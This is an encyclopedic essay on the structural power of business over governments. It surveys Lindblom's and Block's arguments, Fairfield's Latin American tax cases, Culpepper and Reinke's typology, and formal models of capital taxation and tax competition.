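# The structural power of business over governments

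## The claim and the terms needed to test it

The structural power of business is the influence firms and investors have over public policy because of their role in the economy, above all because they decide how much to invest and where. *Structural power of business* (Borenstein-Nativ, 2026) summarises the classic account, in which owners of capital have this influence without actively lobbying. Scholars developed the idea from the late 1960s, largely dropped it in the 1980s, and returned to it after the financial crisis of 2007–2008. They still disagree about how much government action it can explain.

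In Argentina, for example, the income tax exempted interest earnings. The exemption cost the treasury a good deal and benefited people with high incomes, yet governments short of revenue kept it. The political scientist Tasha Fairfield studied this and other tax decisions in Argentina, Bolivia and Chile. In *The Politics of Revenue-Raising Tax Reform in Latin America* (2010), Fairfield attributes the exemption's survival in the 1990s to officials' fear of how investors would react and to the financial sector's strong means of political pressure. That pressure weakened after the economic crisis of 2001, and the government gave its tax agency access to bank records it had been unable to obtain before, but interest still went untaxed. Fairfield attributes this to the expected reaction of investors and the smaller sum the tax could by then raise, and does not list lobbying as a cause for this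 later period. The smaller sum complicates the case, since it also gave officials less reason to fight for the tax, but the case still illustrates how officials can be deterred from a tax because they expect it to drive money away, even if no one lobbies them.

### Why governments need private investment

In a market economy, private firms produce most of the goods and pay most of the wages. They decide where, when and how much to invest based on expected profit, and they hold back if they expect none. Fewer new plants and offices mean fewer jobs and slower growth. Tax revenue also falls, because governments collect much of it from wages, profits and spending. Governments can borrow to fill the gap for a while, but lenders tend to ask a higher return from a government whose economy is shrinking.

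Elections turn this economic dependence into a political one. Hacker and Pierson (2002) argue in *Business Power and Social Policy* that where citizens can influence politicians, the prospect of a backlash against falling investment gives those politicians a strong incentive to keep investment profitable. This pressure comes from separate decisions by thousands of companies, most of which consider only their own orders, so nobody has to organise it.

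### Business as one interest group among many

Postwar American political scientists mostly looked elsewhere for business influence. Pluralists held that policy comes out of competition among many organised groups, such as unions, farmers, professions and firms, and that no group wins every time. As an article in The Public Interest describes this view, business has no advantage that other groups cannot match, and its power rises and falls with public opinion, the performance of the economy and the political skill of particular companies. Pluralists could also point to conflict within business. Firms often struggle with one another and fail to unite against labour or environmental groups, according to the textbook chapter *The Universe of Organized Interests*. If the pluralist account is complete, a researcher can measure the influence of business like that of any other group, by following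 the meetings, the money and the votes.

Charles Lindblom, a Yale political scientist who had worked within the pluralist tradition, broke with it in his 1977 book *Politics and Markets*. He argued that business has a "privileged position" that no union or church can share, because governments depend on business managers for production and employment and so must give them reasons to supply both. Officials may therefore help business in order to protect the economy, and with it the government's chance of re-election, whether or not a lobbyist has asked them to. A reviewer of the book in The New York Review of Books concluded that the study of interest groups as a whole had become "an elaborate way of missing the point". In the same years, the sociologist Fred Block reached a similar position from within Marxism, where the debate had been about whether capitalists rule by placing their own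 people in government.

### Where power comes from and how it works

One of the two distinctions to come out of this debate concerns the source of the influence. *Structural power* comes from a firm's or investor's role in the economy, above all from control of investment. *Instrumental power* comes from political means such as lobbying, donations and personal access. Fairfield, in *Private Wealth and Public Revenue in Latin America*, calls them "investment power" and "political power" for short. A carmaker that pays for a party's campaign is using instrumental power. If the party shelves a levy on engines because it expects that the carmaker would otherwise build its next plant abroad, the influence is structural.

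The other distinction is how the influence takes effect. Power is *automatic* when it works without any act by its holder, and *strategic* ("intentional" in Culpepper and Reinke's early draft) when the holder uses it deliberately. Earlier writers tended to treat "structural" and "automatic" as the same thing. Hacker and Pierson, for example, call the power structural because the pressure arises "automatically and apolitically". Culpepper and Reinke, in *Structural Power and Bank Bailouts*, object that this conflates two questions. They compare business to a poker player. Structural power is her hand of cards, and instrumental power is everything else that might help her win, from a good poker face to the other players' hope that she will one day offer them a job. A strong hand can win because the others fold before seeing it, or because she lays it on the table. Combining the two distinctions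 gives four kinds of influence, shown here with Culpepper and Reinke's own entries.

| | Automatic: no act needed | Strategic: deliberate use |
|---|---|---|
| **Instrumental: political means** | Officials with a pro-business background; the "revolving door" between public office and private jobs | Lobbying; campaign donations |
| **Structural: role in the economy** | Disinvestment, which officials anticipate | The outside option, used in bargaining |

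The outside option is what a party still has if it refuses the deal on offer. For a bank facing a regulator, this is mainly the revenue it earns in other countries. A bank with enough of that revenue can turn a government down without threatening to leave. Culpepper and Reinke built their scheme to explain why healthy British banks resisted their government more successfully than healthy American banks did in the bailouts of 2008.

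Disinvestment, in the lower left cell, is the only entry that requires no intention to influence policy and no sympathy for business among officials. The revolving door comes close, since a regulator who hopes for a job on Wall Street may go easy on a future employer even if nobody has mentioned a job. But that influence disappears if the regulator is replaced by someone who distrusts banks and would never work for one. Disinvestment constrains both regulators. Each firm considers only whether a project will be profitable, and even a government made up entirely of opponents of business has to deal with the combined effect of those decisions. The mechanism does not require investors to be people, so the same question arises for funds that trade by fixed rules and for firms run by AI systems.

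The mechanism does require officials to believe that the measure will hurt investment. Fairfield (2016) argues in *Structural Power in Latin America* that without this belief, structural power is weak or irrelevant to the decision. Economists often disagree about what a given tax will do, so officials may mistakenly drop a harmless measure or adopt one that unexpectedly reduces investment.

The two sources of power also interact through officials' beliefs. Lobbying and media campaigns can create or deepen an official's worry about investment, and warnings are more persuasive when they come from people the official already trusts. In 2014, President Michelle Bachelet of Chile proposed a large tax reform to pay for education, and business owners said that investment would stop and unemployment would rise. The government gave way on core parts of the bill. Fairfield attributes the concessions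 largely to structural power, but the episode falls outside the purely automatic cell because business owners voiced their warnings. The reform passed only because student protests had first broken what Fairfield calls an implicit business veto over tax policy.

Much of the recent literature has moved towards treating structural power as strategic. Culpepper (2016), in *Structural Power and Contemporary Politics*, argues that structural power is not necessarily automatic or decisive, because states need investment and firms need access to the markets that states regulate. Culpepper (2025), in *Business power in contemporary democracies*, adds that organised business is fading as a political force while single large corporations have become central. Tesla's factory in Brandenburg is an example, and Blokland, in *Politics is no Match for Business*, reads Elon Musk's dealings with the state's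 social democratic government as an illustration of Lindblom's argument. When one company's decision is large enough for a government to notice, its managers usually know this, so automatic power becomes hard to distinguish from strategic power. Kalaitzake (2022) challenges the newer writers in *Structural Power without Structure*, and the title suggests the objection that they have left structure out of structural power.

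### Threats, strikes, flight and expectations

Four more terms describe what investors do or what officials expect them to do. An *exit threat* is a stated or expected move of investment, production or services out of a jurisdiction. An *investment strike* is a broad fall in private investment in response to policy, whether or not anyone coordinates it. *Capital flight* is a rapid movement of money out of a country by owners who fear a loss. An *anticipated reaction* is a response that an official expects from others and adjusts to before it happens.

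In practice, exit threats, investment strikes and anticipated reactions overlap. In October 2026 the advisory firm Teneo published a survey of 100 investors who together control £30 trillion. According to Ingham (2026), in *Third of investors would pause UK investment if business taxes rise*, 32 of them would consider halting investment in Britain if the coming Budget sharply raised taxes on business. This is a mild exit threat, because considering a halt commits nobody to one. If the 32 did halt investment, that would be a small investment strike. A Treasury official who read the survey and scaled back the tax rises would be adjusting to an anticipated reaction, even if all the investors would have stayed.

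### Why the claim is hard to test

The claim does not imply that business always wins. Hacker and Pierson derive several more modest predictions from it. Structural power should be greater where investment can move easily and smaller for firms whose assets are fixed in place. It should matter only for policies that officials expect to reduce profits, and the signal to officials should be mixed when a policy helps some firms and hurts others. They also hold that fear of disinvestment can lead a government to rule out options but does not determine which of the remaining ones it chooses, so the details of a law depend on instrumental power. Culpepper and Reinke reject this last limit, because a firm with a good outside option can also bargain over details.

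Predictions of this kind are hard to test because automatic power leaves little to observe. When it works perfectly, the minister never proposes the tax, and the firms have no reason to object or to leave. Political scientists call this outcome a *nondecision*, meaning that an issue is kept off the agenda so that no recorded decision is ever made on it. Woll (2016) warns of an "exercise fallacy", the habit of looking for power only in observable actions that set off a chain of events. Researchers who do this will find the least evidence of structural power where it is strongest.

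The visible record can even suggest the wrong winner. Suppose a parliament debates whether to tax profits at 20 or 21 per cent, and the unions want 21 and get it. In a tally of wins and losses, this is a defeat for business. But if the unions would have liked 35, and ministers had ruled that out months earlier for fear of losing investment, business won the larger contest before the debate began. Hacker and Pierson make the general point that researchers need to explain why some options were considered and others were not, and that the final choice may reveal little about this.

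Silence, on the other hand, proves nothing by itself. A government may leave a tax alone because voters dislike it, because its own economists think it a bad tax, or because nobody has thought of it. A policy that suits investors may also have other causes. Nordqvist (2026), in *OECD finds tax reforms favor investment while budget pressures grow*, describes a review of 92 jurisdictions whose governments kept revenue-raising measures relatively limited in 2025 and offered incentives for investment, despite mounting pressure on their budgets. Fear of disinvestment would produce that pattern, but so would effective lobbying or a sincere belief that investment incentives are good policy. Single cases raise the same difficulty. The Dutch government dropped a plan to tax paper profits (gains on assets the owner has not yet sold) in favour of a levy on capital gains. Carey (2026), in *Netherlands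 drops wealth tax plans amid exodus fears*, reported that the retreat came amid worry that people would leave. Where the case belongs in the table depends on whether ministers came to that worry unprompted or investors and their advisers pressed it on them.

One way to test for fear of disinvestment is to ask what else would be true if it were at work. Hacker and Pierson do this for the American states before the Social Security Act of 1935, when firms could move freely across state lines and the states passed very little social legislation. A general dislike of public spending is an unlikely explanation for the inaction, because between 1902 and 1927 state and local spending on schools and highways, which employers wanted, grew almost tenfold, while the share going to public welfare fell from 3.3 to 1.9 per cent. Reformers and officials also kept trying to negotiate agreements among states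 so that none would have to act alone, which makes sense if each feared losing firms to its neighbours. This is good evidence that the fear mattered, but weaker evidence that it worked automatically, since employers were lobbying hard against many of the same bills.

Researchers have also used several other methods. Economists build formal models to see whether the constraint follows from the incentives of firms and governments alone. Interviews with former presidents and finance ministers can reveal measures they ruled out before anyone could contest them. Historical cases in which governments went ahead with such measures give some idea of how much money left and how fast. Comparisons between countries help separate the effect of a firm's economic position from the effect of its lobbying. Statistical studies track how taxes and regulation change as capital becomes more mobile. Bond prices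 reflect lenders' reactions within hours. Technology companies have publicly threatened to leave several times, and researchers can compare those threats with what the companies later did.

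## The argument from the state's dependence on private investment

Lindblom and Block both published their versions of the argument in 1977. Lindblom started from what companies do for a society and Block from what officials need to stay in office, but they reached nearly the same conclusion.

### Lindblom and the market as a prison

In *Politics and Markets*, Lindblom argues that government officials and business managers share the leadership of a market society. The managers organise the workforce, build up capital and decide how much steel or housing the country produces. Although voters don't elect the managers, Lindblom counts these as public functions because the whole country suffers when managers perform them badly.

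A government can order its officials to do their jobs and forbid companies to do many things, but it cannot normally order a company to build a factory or hire 500 people. It has to give companies an incentive to do so, and Lindblom argues that customers' money is not enough. Blokland recounts that governments in market economies have always also provided roads, schools, tariffs, subsidies and tax breaks. An official who understands this arrangement grants business a privileged position and, Lindblom writes, "does not have to be bribed, duped, or pressured to do so".

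Lindblom's later essay "The Market as Prison" (1982), reprinted in Ferguson and Rogers's *The Political Economy*, looks at what happens when a government does something business dislikes. Lindblom first imagines a political system designed to resist change. In one design, every attempt at reform would automatically bring punishment, before anyone had considered whether the reform was a good one. Lindblom finds no such mechanism in schools, churches or families, but he does find one in markets. If a government raises business taxes or makes firms pay for cleaner air, expected profits fall, firms invest less and people lose their jobs. Lindblom calls this an "automatic punishing recoil".

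A manager who cancels an expansion ahead of new regulations is only being prudent, so the word "punishing" does not imply a motive. Voters blame the government for a slump, so ministers, not managers, lose their posts. Lindblom gave the example of a chemical plant in his own town that smelled bad and irritated people's eyes. Town and state officials were reluctant to act in case the plant moved to another state. Lindblom does not say whether the company had threatened to move, so its influence could have been automatic or strategic.

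Lindblom thought that markets repress change without stopping it. Firms sometimes adapt to a reform, and they often exaggerate the harm it will do. Chrysler blamed environmental rules for its financial troubles, a claim Lindblom thought almost certainly false. Governments can also offset a reform's cost to firms, as when they combined pollution controls with new tax benefits. In such cases business cannot block the reform, but the public pays extra for it.

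Ferguson and Rogers add that Lindblom expected the recoil to persist under public ownership, perhaps in a milder form. On this view, the recoil comes from using inducements to steer production, whoever owns the firms. *Lindblom on The Market As Prison* (Farrelly 2007) summarizes him as concluding that no democratic nation has ever arisen without a market system, and that no market society can become fully democratic. *The Political Economy of Charles E. Lindblom*, a review article, treats the claim that business has privileged power as logically distinct from the claim that the corporation fits badly with democratic theory. Evidence about investment is relevant only to the claim about power.

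*Politics and Markets* also describes kinds of business influence that do not depend on investment. Companies have more money for politics than other groups, an organisation already in place, and easy access to officials. Lindblom suspected that they also shape what voters want. If they do, the structural argument is harder to test, because a government that avoids redistribution may be following voters whom business has persuaded not to ask for it.

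### Block's state managers

Block was responding to a dispute among Marxists over why governments in capitalist countries tend to serve capitalists. In *The State in Capitalist Society* (1969), Ralph Miliband emphasised that senior officials often came from business backgrounds or had close ties to business, and that companies could press a government harder than unions could. Nicos Poulantzas replied that the system itself made the state serve the capitalist class, and that the presence of capitalists in government was an effect of this, not its cause. In *Revising State Theory*, Block (1987) agreed that personnel could not be the whole explanation, but objected that Poulantzas had made the state serve capitalism by definition and had treated structures as if they could act without people. In the mid-1970s, the German sociologist Claus Offe had supplied part of what was missing by arguing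 that, because the state depends on taxes from an economy it does not run, whoever holds office has an interest in private profit.

Block's essay "The Ruling Class Does Not Rule" distinguishes the people who accumulate capital from the people who run the state. Capitalists know their own interests but generally don't know what the system as a whole needs, and no far-sighted group of them looks after it. State managers, meaning elected leaders and senior officials, have to care about the whole economy because they want to keep power. Whatever their ideology, they need revenue, loans and public support, which all depend on private investment. Investors' combined decisions therefore amount to a veto over policy.

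The link between the two groups is *business confidence*, investors' expectation that investment in a country will be profitable and safe. Each firm considers whether taxes will rise, whether workers are likely to cause trouble and whether the government will interfere. Foreign bankers and currency traders make similar judgments. Block stresses how crude these judgments are. Confidence rises when a government restores order, however brutally, and it can fall because of a reform that would help business in the long run. The French middle class welcomed Louis Bonaparte's coup because it promised business as usual, even though it cost them their own political representatives. *Why Businessmen Distrust Their State*, a study of American executives, similarly found a persistent suspicion of government in a group that had benefited disproportionately from government policy.

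Block traces the mechanism through an imagined sequence, distilled from several twentieth-century cases including Chile under Salvador Allende:

- A left-of-centre government wins an election on a programme of major reforms. Currency traders expect inflation and start selling.
- Employers raise prices to protect their profits from higher wages, so inflation does rise. The government can drop its programme to reassure investors, or it can press on.
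- If it presses on, money leaves the country and foreign lenders hold back. The government responds with controls on prices, imports and foreign exchange.
- The controls frighten domestic firms, which can no longer set their own prices or move their money to safety. Investment falls, and unemployment and shortages follow.
- The government could take over private firms to put people back to work, but it promised its voters gradual change and lacks the support for this. It backs down, loses office or falls to a military coup.

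Nobody in this sequence has to intend to topple the government. Block admits that real cases usually also include a hostile press and some conspiracy. Those cases alone therefore cannot show that the economic reactions would have been enough to topple it.

Lobbying and donations play a minor role in this theory. They make officials more receptive to business, but Block compares them to the icing on a cake. The evidence offered is that left-wing parties in Europe have made large concessions to business even when they governed with few business people in office and little business money. This is suggestive but weak, since cautious voters or coalition partners could also explain the concessions. Woll's *Corporate Power Beyond Lobbying* (2019) makes the related claim that lobbying is neither necessary nor sufficient to explain the reach of firms in politics.

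### The argument in five steps

Lindblom and Block share an argument that has five steps:

1. Private firms and investors decide most investment.
2. A policy changes the profit they expect.
3. When expected profit falls, they invest less.
4. Lower investment costs jobs and tax revenue, and eventually votes.
5. Officials foresee this and hold back.

Any of these steps can fail while the others hold. Step 1 is weaker where the government does much of the investing itself. Step 2 depends on the policy, because a new road may raise expected profits and a tax on land may barely affect the return on a new machine. Adam Przeworski and Michael Wallerstein later built a formal model to examine whether a government can tax profits without reducing investment. At step 3, a firm with nowhere better to put its money may invest anyway. Step 4 takes time, and voters may blame a foreign war or the central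 bank for the slump.

Step 5 depends only on what officials believe, so it can happen even when steps 2 and 3 would not have. This also means that the governments that did provoke a downturn are not a typical sample. They were probably more determined than most, or worse at predicting how investors would react.

Lindblom says that merely debating a reform can reduce investment. But investors who were certain that officials would back down would have no reason to react to a debate. A debate can therefore reduce investment, and officials can back down in response, only if investors are unsure what the government will do. This may be why newly elected reformers alarm investors most.

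### War, depression and the New Deal

Block's theory has to explain why governments grew as much as they did during the twentieth century if investors dislike taxes and regulation and have a veto. Block answers that when workers demand better services or protection from the market, officials weigh the harm to business confidence against the danger that conflict will escalate and threaten their own position. Officials also know that a larger state would give them more power. In ordinary times they tend to grant concessions in a form that business can tolerate. For instance, a government that expands schooling under pressure from workers is likely to use the schools to train the kind of workforce employers need.

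Larger reforms come when the veto is weak. In a major war, the government tends to control the movement of capital across borders, and military orders keep factories busy. A firm that cut back in protest would also look unpatriotic. In a deep depression, investment has already collapsed, so the threat of a further fall matters less, and the public badly wants a recovery. Postwar reconstruction has a similar effect. Once the economy recovers, the veto returns. Business then campaigns to undo the changes, and officials give up some of their new powers and keep others.

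The New Deal, the American reforms of the 1930s, is the natural test case. Skocpol, in *Political Response to Capitalist Crisis*, used it to compare three kinds of Marxist theory, with Poulantzas and Block representing two of them. The third, known as corporate liberalism, holds that far-sighted leaders of big business designed the reforms to save capitalism. Skocpol concentrated on two laws:

- **The National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933** suspended antitrust rules and let each industry draw up codes that regulated wages and hours, raised prices and limited production. It also endorsed workers' right to organise.
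- **The Wagner Act of 1935** enforced that right. It protected union members from harassment by employers and created a board that could hold union elections and investigate unfair practices.

Skocpol concludes that corporate liberalism fails to explain even the parts of the New Deal that seem to suit it best, and that its defenders can maintain it only by selecting their facts. The theory looks plausible for the 1933 law because business people drafted and enforced the codes. Its defenders also point out that a council of bankers and executives endorsed the Social Security Act.

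Block's account fits the Wagner Act better than the 1933 law, since officials sided with militant workers when investors had less left to withhold. The 1933 law was partly an attempt to restore business confidence, even though Block's exception should have been strongest then. Block can reply that officials in a depression still need a recovery, and therefore investors. This reasonable reply makes the exception less clear-cut.

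Skocpol's main criticism of all three theories is that they give too little weight to the organisation of the state and the political parties, which shaped what the New Deal could achieve. Officials had every reason to want a healthy economy in the 1930s, but this did not give them the means to produce one, and high unemployment ended only when the country mobilised for the Second World War. Skocpol also notes that Block developed his theory partly from the history of the New Deal, so its fit with that history does not independently confirm it.

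### Who counts as business

Firms often want different things from the government. Block gives the example of carmakers and oil companies, which have opposite interests in the price of petrol. These divisions weaken business as a lobby, but they matter less to the automatic mechanism, which can operate without agreement among firms as long as a policy reduces investment overall.

In 1981 Robert Hessen edited *Does Big Business Rule America?*, a volume of critical commentaries on *Politics and Markets*. In a passage reproduced in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2023), Hessen accuses Lindblom of accepting the loss of economic freedom as long as the process is democratic. This objection is about values and does not challenge any of the five steps. Another objection is that Lindblom confuses business, the sector that employs most American workers, with a small group of top executives in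 large corporations.

This second objection is a serious problem for Lindblom's account of lobbying, because small businesses typically have no office in Washington, but it does less harm to the structural argument. David Vogel, a political scientist and persistent critic of Lindblom, cites a figure from The Economist that companies with 20 or fewer employees created two-thirds of new American jobs between 1968 and 1976. The owners of these companies also respond to expected profit, though few will ever negotiate with a minister. If they do much of the hiring, a single corporation has less leverage than Lindblom's critics took him to claim, but the automatic mechanism may be just as strong.

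### How often business loses

Vogel argues more broadly that political scientists can explain business power with the ordinary tools of interest-group politics. In his view, business loses too often to hold a uniquely privileged position. *The Corporate Class in American Politics* describes a "string of political defeats" for corporations in the 1960s and 1970s, when public-interest groups learned to work together in Congress and the courts. The United States created federal agencies for the environment and workplace safety in 1970, and another for consumer products in 1972. All three imposed costs on companies, and none was a wartime or depression measure.

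Lindblom replies that business does not have to win every time, and that governments often soften a defeat with tax relief or loans. But no evidence could refute the theory if every business victory confirms it and every defeat counts as one that business could tolerate. A fairer test would be to look for measures that officials adopted in ordinary times and kept without compensating business, even though they expected a substantial fall in investment. Many such measures, with no serious downturn afterwards, would be strong evidence against both writers.

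The defeats began during the long boom of the 1960s, when governments could take growth for granted. Dissent's *Business and American Politics*, a review of a book by Vogel, places the resurgence of corporate power in the second half of the 1970s, after the economy had weakened. This seems to contradict Block, who argues that a depression weakens business. Both could be right if business gains power in a mild slump but loses it in a collapse. In a boom, officials may worry little about losing some investment. They may worry a great deal in a mild slump, and less again in a collapse, when there is not much investment left to lose.

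Vogel (1987), in *Political Science and the Study of Corporate Power*, makes three more specific objections to Lindblom. One, against step 4, is that Lindblom exaggerates how much the economy's performance depends on investment decisions. Consumer spending, exports and interest rates matter too, and voters may not notice a modest fall in investment. This limits the argument to policies with large effects, or to places where a few projects dominate the local economy.

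Vogel also argues that Lindblom underestimates politicians' options for influencing business decisions. Lindblom had proposed one himself. He observed that defence contractors accept close government control in return for assured profits, and suggested that a government might buy other firms' compliance in the same way. McNaugher (1980), in *Business and Bureaucracy*, a RAND Corporation paper, compared this proposal with the Pentagon's experience. He agreed that contractors accept a good deal of control, but many of them have no other customer. Suppliers with civilian markets had been leaving defence work, partly because of the paperwork, although RAND researchers attributed most of the decline to falling demand after the Vietnam War. McNaugher concluded that firms with other ways to make money would charge a high price for giving up their autonomy. He meant this as a criticism of Lindblom's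 remedy, but it also supports Lindblom's diagnosis, because it suggests that firms with good alternatives are the most expensive to control.

### Whether workers have the same power

Vogel's remaining objection is that business people are not the only people who need inducements. Teachers, nurses and train drivers also do their jobs badly, or not at all, if conditions become bad enough. Lindblom had anticipated this point in 1982, writing that workers may slow down and professors may grumble, but a gradual loss of effort is hard to measure and imposes no obvious penalty across society. A strike can impose such a penalty, but a union has to organise it, pay for it and persuade its members to give up wages, whereas a firm that cancels an investment saves money and needs nobody else's agreement.

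Some reviewers of *Politics and Markets* doubted that the difference was so large. Blokland quotes Cedric Sandford, who wrote in 1979 that British unions seemed to control output and employment as much as business did. Alan Wolfe added that strikes and communist parties in Italy and France limited what capital could do. If favouring business too much risks widespread unrest, officials have to anticipate that unrest as well as the reaction of business, but the five steps describe only the reaction of business. Block accepts much of this, since he gives pressure from below a large part in the growth of the state.

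Lindblom conceded that British unions were unusually strong, but suggested that a market economy might need so much business influence that even modest challenges to it would disrupt growth. Blokland believes that later events proved him right. Strikes helped to bring down the Labour government in 1979, its Conservative successor weakened the unions, and union membership fell from 13 million in 1979 to 6.4 million in 2021. Workers, too, could therefore help to drive a government from office, but the next government was hostile to their unions, whereas in Block's account a fall in investment pushes the next government towards what investors want.

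## Formal models of taxation, investment and capital mobility

Lindblom and Block argued that redistribution reduces investment, but neither derived this from a model of what investors gain and lose. Coram (1994), in *Structural Dependence*, describes a consensus among Marxian and neoclassical economists that private control of investment limits how far governments can redistribute. Przeworski and Wallerstein (1988), in *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital*, had already shown that this limit holds for taxes that investors expect but not for taxes already in force. Also in the 1980s, economists built a different model, in which governments compete with each other for the same capital.

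### Taxing profits without reducing investment

In Przeworski and Wallerstein's model, owners of capital decide how much of their profit to invest, and the government sets taxes and transfers. Przeworski and Wallerstein conclude that the government can move consumption from owners to wage earners and still keep investment going. With suitable taxes and transfers in place, "virtually any distribution of consumption" between the two groups is compatible with continued private investment.

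A tax's effect on investment depends on its design. Suppose an investment of 100 returns 120 a year later, and its owner will not invest for less than 15 per cent. A tax of 50 per cent on the gain takes 10, which cuts the return from 20 to 10 per cent, so the owner drops the project.

Now suppose the government taxes all receipts at 50 per cent but lets the owner deduct the whole investment of 100 from other taxable profits in the year it is made. The deduction saves the owner 50 in tax, so the project costs the owner only 50. A year later it returns 120, of which the owner keeps 60. Because the government has in effect paid half the cost and taken half the receipts, the owner earns 20 per cent, the same as with no tax.

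Wallerstein and Przeworski (1995), in *Capital Taxation with Open Borders*, describe such a tax as one on "uninvested profits", which is equivalent to a full deduction for investment. With a 50 percent tax and a 20 percent return, an owner with 100 of profit can consume 50 today, or invest all 100 and consume 60 after tax next year. Without the tax, the owner could consume 100 today or 120 next year. The tax halves the owner's consumption in either case, but investing still increases it by a fifth. The government can pass the revenue to wage earners.

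Little of that revenue comes from new projects that earn just enough to satisfy their owners, because the government has paid half the cost of those projects. Most comes from unusually profitable projects and from factories built before the tax existed. *Vanishing Tax on Capital Income in the Open Economy* similarly treats the return on existing capital as a pure rent, meaning income that the government can tax without discouraging anything, whereas a tax on the return to new investment slows growth.

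The result holds only if the tax rate stays the same and the firm has other profits from which to deduct the investment. A new company with no other profits would pay the full 100 and keep 60, unless the government sent it a refund. The result also covers only taxes, and many of the policies that business resists are regulations. If Lindblom's chemical plant had to buy a filter for 10, an investment of 110 would return 120, and the return would fall to 9 per cent with or without the deduction. The government could pay for the filter, but then the public would bear the cost, as Lindblom said.

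### When investors expect a tax

The same tax reduces investment if owners expect it. Suppose the government announces it this year and applies it from next year. An owner who invests 100 today cannot deduct the investment, because the tax does not yet apply. Next year the project returns 120, the government takes 60, and the owner has lost 40. The owner does much better by spending the profit now, free of tax, or by waiting a year to invest with the deduction. Przeworski and Wallerstein conclude that the state may therefore depend on capital in a "dynamic sense", because a policy that does not reduce investment once in place can still reduce it in the period before.

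The tax can deter investment even when owners are not certain it is coming. If the owner in the example needs to get back 115 on average, a one-in-twelve chance of the tax uses up the whole margin. A long election campaign can create that much doubt, as can a published programme such as the one on which François Mitterrand won the French presidency in 1981.

A government could shorten the dangerous period by applying the tax from the day it announces it, although a party that campaigns on a tax can hardly keep it secret. It could also promise to let owners deduct this year's investment next year. The owner would then pay tax on 20 instead of 120 and keep 110, which is still less than 115, so the government would have to add interest to the deduction. Owners would also have to trust the promise, and those most worried about a new government are the least likely to trust it.

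An expected tax cut has the opposite effect. If the rate will fall from 50 to 25 per cent next year, an investment that costs the owner 50 today returns 90 after tax. Investment may therefore jump when a party friendly to business wins an election, even if the lower tax would not change investment in the long run. Similarly, a slump after a left-wing victory is poor evidence that the economy could not have supported the party's programme once it was in force.

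A stable, suitably designed tax breaks the link between redistribution and investment in the five-step argument, but the expectation of a new tax restores it. On this account, a country with long-established high taxes on profit can keep them with little loss of investment, while a country that wants to introduce them must first go through a transition in which investors expect the tax and invest less. Officials who look only at the transition may conclude that the tax itself is impossible.

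Wallerstein and Przeworski extended the model to open economies because governments had been removing controls on capital. They report that exports and imports of capital had grown at twice the rate of trade in goods since 1980. They find that capital mobility tightens the limits on taxation only when investors expect taxes to rise, and conclude that mobility does not convincingly explain why tax rates fell in rich countries after 1975.

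To see why, suppose in the same example that a foreign project also returns 20 per cent, and that the home government cannot tax its proceeds but allows deductions only for investment at home. With a stable tax, an owner who sends profit abroad first pays 50, then invests the other 50 and receives 60, the same as at home. If the tax starts next year, the owner can send the full 100 abroad today and receive 120, against 60 at home. An owner who could not move money abroad would have had to spend it or hold it back to avoid the tax.

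However, equal rates of return do not settle every decision about location. Suppose a company owns a patent and will build only one plant, which costs 100 and returns 150 wherever it stands. In the taxing country, the government in effect bears half the cost and takes half the return, so the company pays 50 and keeps 75, a gain of 25. In a country with no tax, it gains 50. The rate of return is 50 per cent in both places, but the company prefers the country with no tax because its total gain there is twice as large.

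### Competition for mobile capital

In *tax competition*, governments set lower taxes to attract or keep mobile investment or profits. The economist Wallace Oates wrote in 1972 that local officials who want to attract business may keep taxes, and therefore services, too low. The standard formal models of this problem are in Zodrow and Mieszkowski's *Pigou, Tiebout, Property Taxation, and the Underprovision of Local Public Goods* (1986) and Wilson's *A theory of interregional tax competition* (1986).

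Zodrow and Mieszkowski imagine many identical jurisdictions, which could equally be countries. The total amount of capital is fixed, and its owners can move it anywhere at no cost, but land cannot move. Wilson's later survey, *Theories of Tax Competition*, treats labour as the immobile factor, and the reasoning is the same. Each government pays for public services with a tax on every unit of capital inside its borders, and it can use other taxes only up to a fixed limit. It tries to make its residents as well off as possible. It is too small to affect what capital earns elsewhere, and it assumes that other governments will not respond to its decisions.

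Owners will keep capital in a country only if it earns as much there, after tax, as it could earn abroad. Suppose capital earns 10 per cent a year abroad. In a small country, the first pound of capital yields 20 per cent a year, and the yield on each further pound is lower by one percentage point for every £1 billion already invested. Without a tax, owners invest £10 billion, because the last pound then yields 10 per cent. If the government taxes capital at 2 per cent of its value each year, the last pound has to yield 12 per cent, so owners move £2 billion abroad.

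| Annual amounts, except capital | Capital in the country | Output | Paid to owners of that capital | Tax revenue | Left for workers and landowners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | £10bn | £1,500m | £1,000m | £0 | £500m |
| This country alone taxes capital at 2% | £8bn | £1,280m | £800m | £160m | £320m |
| Every country taxes capital at 2% | £10bn | £1,500m | £800m | £200m | £500m |

When the country acts alone, the owners of capital lose nothing. They earn £800 million there and another £200 million on the capital they have moved abroad. Workers have less equipment and produce less, so wages and land rents fall. Workers and landowners lose £180 million so that the government can collect £160 million. A direct tax on wages or rents would have raised the same sum and cost them only £160 million, as long as people kept working as before.

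If every country imposes the tax, owners of capital cannot escape it. The after-tax return falls from 10 to 8 per cent everywhere, and owners bear the whole burden. Their leverage in this model therefore comes from the division of the world into separate governments.

A government acting alone has to count the capital it expects to lose as part of the cost of its services. In Zodrow and Mieszkowski's model, it stops adding services when the last pound spent is worth 1/(1 − Tφ/K) to residents, where *T* is the tax rate, *K* is the capital in the jurisdiction, and *φ* is the capital the government expects to lose per unit increase in the tax rate. If *T* is 2, *φ* is 1 and *K* is 8, the last pound has to be worth £1.33, so the government rejects a school worth £1.20 for every pound it costs. If all governments raised the tax together, each pound of spending would cost their residents only £1,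 and they would all be better off with the school.

Governments in the model still tax capital if they have to pay for services that way, but they tax it less than their residents would choose if all governments could act together. This result falls short of a *race to the bottom*, in which governments repeatedly cut taxes or standards because each fears losing investment to the others.

No capital moves in the final outcome. The jurisdictions are identical, so they all settle on the same tax, and the same amount of capital stays in each. Governments refrain from taxing more because each expects that capital would leave if it did, which makes this a pure case of anticipated reaction.

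Nobody in this model lobbies either, so the constraint is automatic. But every resident owns the same share of land and capital, and all are worse off, so the model does not show that capitalists have power over workers. Showing that would require unequal ownership. In the example, people who live mainly on returns from capital lose when every country taxes it but not when only one does, so they have reason to prefer competition between governments.

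Zodrow and Mieszkowski's model also seems to contradict Wallerstein and Przeworski, who found that mobility hardly matters when taxes are stable, because the two models consider different taxes. Zodrow and Mieszkowski's governments tax each unit of capital with no deduction for investment. If those governments could raise as much as they liked from a head tax, an equal charge on every resident, they would not tax capital at all, and services would reach the efficient level. Wilson notes that many people think a tax of this kind, the British poll tax, helped drive Margaret Thatcher from office. A head tax would also not help a government that wanted owners of capital to pay more. A tax on uninvested profits could make them pay more, which is why the choice of tax matters so much to the structural argument.

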